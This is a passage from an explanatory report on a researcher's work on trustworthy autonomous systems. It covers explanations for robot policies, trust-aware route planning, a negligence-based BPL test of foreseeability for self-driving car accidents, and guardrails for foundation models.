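where δ is a positive constant that keeps the division stable when a dose is zero. Changing a dose from 0.10 to 0.12 units adds about 0.2 to the total. The program then trains a policy that earns a high reward while keeping *D* small. In the paper's example, the original hour scored 12.8, and an alternative with a distance of 1.13 scored 13.7. Doctors can also fix some of the doses in advance, such as 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

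For a single simulated patient, the method found a better alternative for 53% of the test hours, compared with 44% when the team reran the original policy. On a simulated moon landing, the figures were 81% and 61%. The alternatives show what would have worked better, but not why the original policy chose as it did. The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether patients or doctors would understand the alternatives or trust the system more appropriately after seeing them.

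Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested explanations on people. They studied teams of robots in which each robot follows its own learned policy and sees only its surroundings. The order in which a team completes its tasks is often uncertain, so the explanations distinguish what must happen from what may happen. For example, for two robots to complete task C, task A must be complete and task B may need to be.

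In the first of two experiments, 20 people answered questions using summaries of what the robots did. They answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with summaries from an adapted older method, but did not rate the new ones as significantly more trustworthy. In the second, 21 people used explanations to predict the robots' behaviour. They made more correct predictions with the new explanations and rated them higher on all seven scales, including trust.

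The first experiment is useful because understanding improved without a clear rise in trust. That result is acceptable if the aim is calibration, since someone who understands a robot better may have good reason to trust it less. Correct predictions are better evidence of well-founded trust than a rating is. However, nobody in either experiment had to decide whether to rely on a robot, and the program did not choose its explanations according to how much the user trusted it. Boggess and colleagues leave interactive use to future work, so these experiments do not test explanations as control signals.

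### When a system plans to be trusted

A system that plans to raise trust may produce over-reliance. In the route experiment, the car and the incidents were the same for both groups, but the route led one group to trust the car more. The extra trust did no harm because the team assumed the car never failed, but a favourable order of incidents might also raise trust in a car that does fail.

The extended version of the study makes this concern more concrete, because Sheng and colleagues also use trust itself as a goal. Their planner picks the shortest route when it optimizes only for distance, but a longer one when it optimizes only for the driver's trust on arrival. The trust goal does not depend on whether the car deserves that trust.

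Their main reward function gives −9 points for failing to handle a pedestrian safely, 3 for success and 0 for a takeover. If the car succeeds with probability *p*, leaving it in control earns 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.75. A car that failed at one pedestrian crossing in five would still score better by driving than by handing over. The team chose these numbers for a demonstration, and a real car would need a far larger penalty.

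Ethical restrictions kept crashes and near-crashes out of the online videos, so the team could estimate how trust changes after the car succeeds or the driver takes over, but not how far it falls after the car fails. A planner needs that last estimate to correct excessive trust.

Feng's emphasis has changed, though perhaps less than her wording suggests. In the interview she worried about under-trust, and her 2021 project slide lists "increase user trust and acceptance" as a potential benefit. The route-planning paper from the same year also warned about over-trust. In her 2026 statement, she writes about calibration, which covers both errors. The interview was about whether people would accept self-driving cars and was meant for a general audience, so it is weak evidence that she once overlooked over-trust. The change of goal still matters because people can come to trust a car more without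 it becoming more reliable, whereas calibrated trust has to match how well the car performs.

None of these experiments measures warranted trust, meaning trust that matches a system's reliability. The route study measured trust and takeovers, and the monitoring study measured safety in simulation. A direct test would need a simulated car with known weaknesses, for instance one that handles 99% of pedestrians but only 80% of obstacles. Drivers with warranted trust would learn to take over mainly at obstacles. Researchers could give explanations to some drivers and compare their crashes with those of the other drivers.

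## What has Feng said about accountability and wider AI risk?

Even a well-shielded car will sometimes crash, and a court may then have to decide whether anyone is liable. Feng has worked on this question since 2021 with Bryan Choi, a law professor who studies software liability.

### The accountable software project

The National Science Foundation funded their project under a programme called Designing Accountable Software Systems. *Designing Accountable Software Systems (DASS)*, a funding notice from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, summarises the programme's premise that software now has to comply with laws, which have long applied to people and organisations. *Curriculum Vitae for Bryan H. Choi* lists the award as $750,000 for 2021 to 2024. Choi held posts in law and computer science at Ohio State University at the time, and moved to Colorado in 2025. Colorado Law (2025) credits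 Choi's work on software liability with influencing policy discussions on national cybersecurity strategy.

According to the University of Virginia's announcement of the project, Feng and Choi wanted to help engineers design safety-critical software that is accountable under various regulations. They also wanted to offer legal insight into how regulators could extend or amend their current approaches. As a hypothetical example, engineers could make the handover car record what its cameras detected and when it asked the driver to take over, so that investigators can reconstruct a crash. A legal scholar might recommend that regulators require such a record from every manufacturer.

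The project also planned workshops for software designers and lawyers. In February 2023 Feng and Choi, with the computer scientist Sarit Kraus and the law professor Christopher Yoo, introduced the AAAI-23 Bridge, a one-day meeting on AI and law at a large AI conference. A question in the announcement was how regulators should assure the safety of AI in medical devices and autonomous vehicles.

Feng's own slides for the meeting, *Toward Safe and Accountable AI Systems* (Feng, 2023), were brief. One is headed "Growing concerns on AI safety and accountability". The longest passage quotes a principle from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, that organisations should answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even when they cannot explain in detail how those algorithms reached their results. The principle suits Feng's subject because a neural network's maker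 often can't explain why the network misread a scene.

### Why rewards, principles and simulations fall short

*Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess, Robert Kim, Choi and Feng, 2025) came two years later and is the research paper that deals most directly with accountability. It begins with an automated car approaching a pedestrian who is walking along the pavement. The car can follow slowly and keep stopping, or pass quickly and risk a collision if the pedestrian steps into the road. The team asks how a car could make a choice like this that people would later accept.

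Most autonomous systems choose the action with the highest reward or the lowest cost. If the designers set the costs badly, a vehicle's lowest-cost action may be to stay parked. Designers also have to decide how much danger to accept to avoid a given delay, and people disagree about that. Broad ethical principles such as justice or doing no harm don't settle this either. Kraus and colleagues object that they are contested, depend on the situation and are hard to build into a working system.

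Manufacturers currently set limits by simulating an event many times, recording variables such as speed and location, and treating behaviour within the resulting range as safe. Kraus and colleagues consider these limits too rigid and point out that simulations can omit things any driver would expect. If no simulation included a child running after a ball, the method would classify the child's appearance as unforeseeable.

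Their alternative comes from negligence law, where a person is generally liable only for harm that they foresaw or that a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen. The BPL formula, also called the Hand formula, compares the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the loss:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a shop could put up a $300 railing, and without it there is a 1% chance of a $50,000 injury. The expected loss is $500, so the shop should have put up the railing.

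### The reasonable vehicle

The formula uses the values that a reasonable actor would have assigned, so the team first has to define a reasonable vehicle. They reject the human driver as the standard. At high speed, an automated car may predict other vehicles' movements better than a person can, which could make it more culpable for a crash. But it may be worse at understanding a cyclist who tries to make eye contact before crossing.

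Kraus and colleagues instead propose a library of standards for particular events, such as changing lanes. One expert builds a set of scenarios and another checks that they are realistic and complete. For example, the set could include two cars moving into the same lane at once, but not a plane landing on the highway. The vehicle's software then chooses its actions in each scenario, and the experts revise the set until the second expert accepts the behaviour as reasonable. A language model could save labour by drafting scenarios from accident reports, insurance claims and court cases under an expert's supervision.

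The team calculates the burden as the difference in expected reward between the best plan by the real vehicle's own calculations and the best plan under the reasonable standard. For the probability, a program works out which situations the reasonable vehicle could reach in the time available and how likely each harmful outcome is. For the loss, it looks up the cost of each outcome in a table based on insurance or legal data, multiplies each cost by its probability, and adds the results.

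### Two accidents, worked through

In the first case, an automated car is speeding through a quiet neighbourhood when a ball rolls into the road. The car carries on and kills a child who runs after the ball. It had calculated a cost of 9,000 for continuing and 37,000 for stopping abruptly, because of the delay and discomfort. The burden is the difference, 28,000.

The team evaluates the situation three seconds before the collision. At that point they put the chance of a death at 60%, a serious injury at 25% and no accident at 15%. Their costs come from the National Safety Council, a US safety organisation: $1,869,000 for a death, $162,000 for a serious injury and $7,100 for a crash without injury, which they also use for no accident. The expected loss is therefore

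0.60 × 1,869,000 + 0.25 × 162,000 + 0.15 × 7,100 = 1,162,965

This is about 42 times the burden. Kraus and colleagues conclude that the accident was foreseeable and that the car's decision was unacceptable.

In the second case the child runs onto a busy highway and the car is driving below the speed limit. Continuing costs 36,000. An abrupt stop costs 1,914,000, because the vehicle behind would hit the car and might kill its passengers. The burden is 1,878,000. The team evaluates this case two seconds before the collision, with a 45% chance of a death, 15% of a serious injury and 40% of no accident:

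0.45 × 1,869,000 + 0.15 × 162,000 + 0.40 × 7,100 = 868,190

The burden is now more than twice the expected loss, so the team calls the accident unforeseeable and the car's decision acceptable.

The paper also gives the odds at other moments, from which the remaining expected losses follow.

| Seconds before the collision | Neighbourhood (burden 28,000) | Highway (burden 1,878,000) |
|---|---|---|
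| 4 | 7,100 | 7,100 |
| 3 | 1,162,965 | 379,480 |
| 2 | 1,527,600 | 868,190 |
| 1 | 1,869,000 | 1,869,000 |

If the burden stays fixed, moving the neighbourhood calculation back by one second reverses the result. The team chose three seconds because the car could not predict the accident four seconds ahead and could not avoid it with two seconds left. But this car was speeding, and a slower one might have stopped in two seconds. A calculation that begins when the ball appears leaves out the earlier decision to speed, which Kraus and colleagues themselves consider unreasonable in a neighbourhood.

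In the highway case, the result is the same whichever moment is chosen, as long as the burden stays fixed. Even one second before the collision, when the child's death is certain, the expected loss of 1,869,000 is still below the burden of 1,878,000. But the burden should change too, since the team acknowledges that precautions usually cost less when taken earlier. That burden is also for an abrupt stop, and the car could have slowed gradually after seeing the ball at three seconds. Suppose slowing gradually would have cost 20,000 and halved the expected loss of 379,480. The car would then have acted unreasonably by not slowing down, even though it was right not to stop abruptly.

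The results depend less on the cost table than on what the team assumed about the passenger. In the neighbourhood, the terms for serious injury and no accident add up to 41,565, which exceeds the burden even without the term for death. On the highway, with the burden fixed, the price of the child's death would have to rise above about $4.1 million to reverse the result. But the burden is exactly 9,000 more than the price of one death, which suggests that the team counted a passenger's death as certain. If so, a higher price for every death would raise both sides of the comparison and leave the result unchanged. If being hit from behind instead killed the passenger 45% of the time, the same reasoning would give a burden of about 850,000, and the child's death would become foreseeable.

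### Units, judges and missing answers

Both examples also assume that the two sides of the formula use the same units. The loss is in dollars, but the burden comes from a reward function that engineers wrote to train the car. If one point of reward were worth $50, the burden in the neighbourhood example would be $1.4 million and the accident would count as unforeseeable. Kraus and colleagues say the values must be normalised and suggest tying the reward function to the costs in the loss table. That would work for a car designed with this test in mind, but for other cars someone would have to convert the rewards to dollars after the crash, when the manufacturer has an interest in the result.

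The calculation also requires access to the car's policy and rewards, and the team lists the opacity of these models as an obstacle. Under the principle Feng quoted in 2023, an organisation would be responsible even if it could not explain its algorithm. The BPL method, by contrast, requires a fairly detailed account of the car's expected gains.

Nobody can yet check whether the method gives the right answers, because few accidents involving autonomous systems have been reported and existing driving data has no labels for foreseeability. Kraus and colleagues could ask experts to supply these labels, but they expect lawyers and vehicle engineers to disagree, and they worry that ordinary drivers would judge the car by their own driving. They also leave open who should appoint the experts who define a reasonable vehicle. An expert employed by the manufacturer might leave out scenarios in which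 its cars do badly.

The proposal is therefore a research agenda with two illustrative cases, and the team presents it as one. Its main advantage over a hidden reward function is that other people can dispute its numbers. For example, a court could see that the highway result depends on a passenger's death and ask for evidence about rear-end collisions.

### Foreseeability or breach of duty?

Kraus and colleagues describe the BPL formula as a dominant way for courts to assess reasonable foreseeability. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), a law article on AI agents, gives a different account, in which US courts consider foreseeability at three points in a negligence case. A judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, and most states treat foreseeability as relevant to that decision. A jury then decides whether the defendant breached that duty by failing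 to take reasonable care. The jury also decides proximate cause by asking whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk the defendant created.

When courts consider breach, they weigh the likelihood of harm, its severity and the possible precautions. Abungu cites the 1947 *Carroll Towing* case for this. On this account, foreseeability is one input to the formula, since the jury asks how likely the harm would have seemed to a reasonable person. The jury uses the result to decide whether the defendant should have taken the precaution.

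In the highway case, the team estimates a 45% chance that the child will die and then calls the accident unforeseeable. In ordinary legal terms the death was foreseeable, but the car acted reasonably, because stopping would have put its passengers in even greater danger. The manufacturer would probably win either way, but the label matters because a judge who finds at the duty stage that the harm was unforeseeable can end the case before a jury considers any precautions. A manufacturer might also see less reason to design for a danger that a court had called unforeseeable.

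Abungu wants courts to make it easier for injured people to establish a duty of care. The article argues that AI systems are opaque and unpredictable partly because developers chose performance over interpretability, so developers should not escape liability by pointing to that unpredictability. Under this proposal, judges would treat physical injury from an agent's malfunction, misalignment or misuse as a foreseeable category of harm, and juries would still examine the facts of each case when deciding on breach and proximate cause.

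The BPL calculation fits that scheme well if its users treat it as evidence about breach. Its arithmetic would stay the same, but "foreseeable" would become "failed to take reasonable care". Abungu also notes that courts can find an industry's customary practice inadequate, which supports the team's refusal to rely on manufacturers' simulation limits. Abungu's article covers only negligence, though, and many claims over defective cars would fall under product liability, where foreseeability plays a different role.

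### Wider AI risk

Feng's strongest known warning about AI is her 2025 remark about catastrophic failures. Her examples were vehicles, medical devices and smart cities. A catastrophe in this sense is a fatal crash or a dangerous dose of insulin, and she did not mention AI escaping human control in the remark. The current version of the page has a similar scope. On it, Feng lists autonomous driving, healthcare AI and robotics as the applications of her work.

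The 2023 meeting came slightly closer to general-purpose AI. Feng, Kraus and colleagues (2023), in *AAAI-23 Bridge*, listed open challenges that included the effects of proposed regulations such as the EU's AI Act, the role of AI standards and, as the last item, "ChatGPT!", which was then about two months old. The slide is a list of topics for discussion and contains no position on any of them.

Feng's funding is also linked to advanced AI. Schmidt Sciences lists her under its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, but the listing gives no project title, year or amount. The programme's 2026 call for proposals concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Schmidt Sciences asked researchers to study why these models learn goals that fail in new conditions, how to control what they learn, and how to oversee systems whose work people cannot check directly.

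Those aims may have little to do with Feng's award. The call closed on 17 May 2026 and her listing was online by 1 May, so the money probably came from an earlier round. The Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports another researcher's award from 2025, so there was at least one round that year. An earlier call, Schmidt Sciences' *AI Safety Science*, concerned the safety of models that do extra reasoning while answering. The project list in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* includes INSPECT, a project on this kind of reasoning in robots. INSPECT would suit Feng's field, but the list names no investigators.

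Feng appears to have made no public statement about existential risk, superintelligence, a pause in AI development or the regulation of frontier models, so her views on these subjects are unclear.

Other researchers have begun to apply the methods of her field to language models. An intermediate case is *SafeDec*, a 2026 method that blocks or discourages unsafe actions in robots controlled by large pretrained models. In simulated buildings it made the robots follow safety rules much more often, although the strict version sometimes stopped them from completing their tasks. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies the approach to conversation, which it treats as a path that should stay within a safe region. One model proposes a reply, and an observer model checks it against rules written by people, then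 lets it through, asks for another or redirects the conversation. The system was used for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils at school. Like a robot's shield, it acts before an unsafe reply reaches the user, but it has to infer from the conversation whether someone is becoming distressed, whereas a robot's shield can check the distance to a wall. The paper therefore offers no absolute formal guarantees, since the system may misjudge the state of the conversation and social norms are hard to turn into exact rules.
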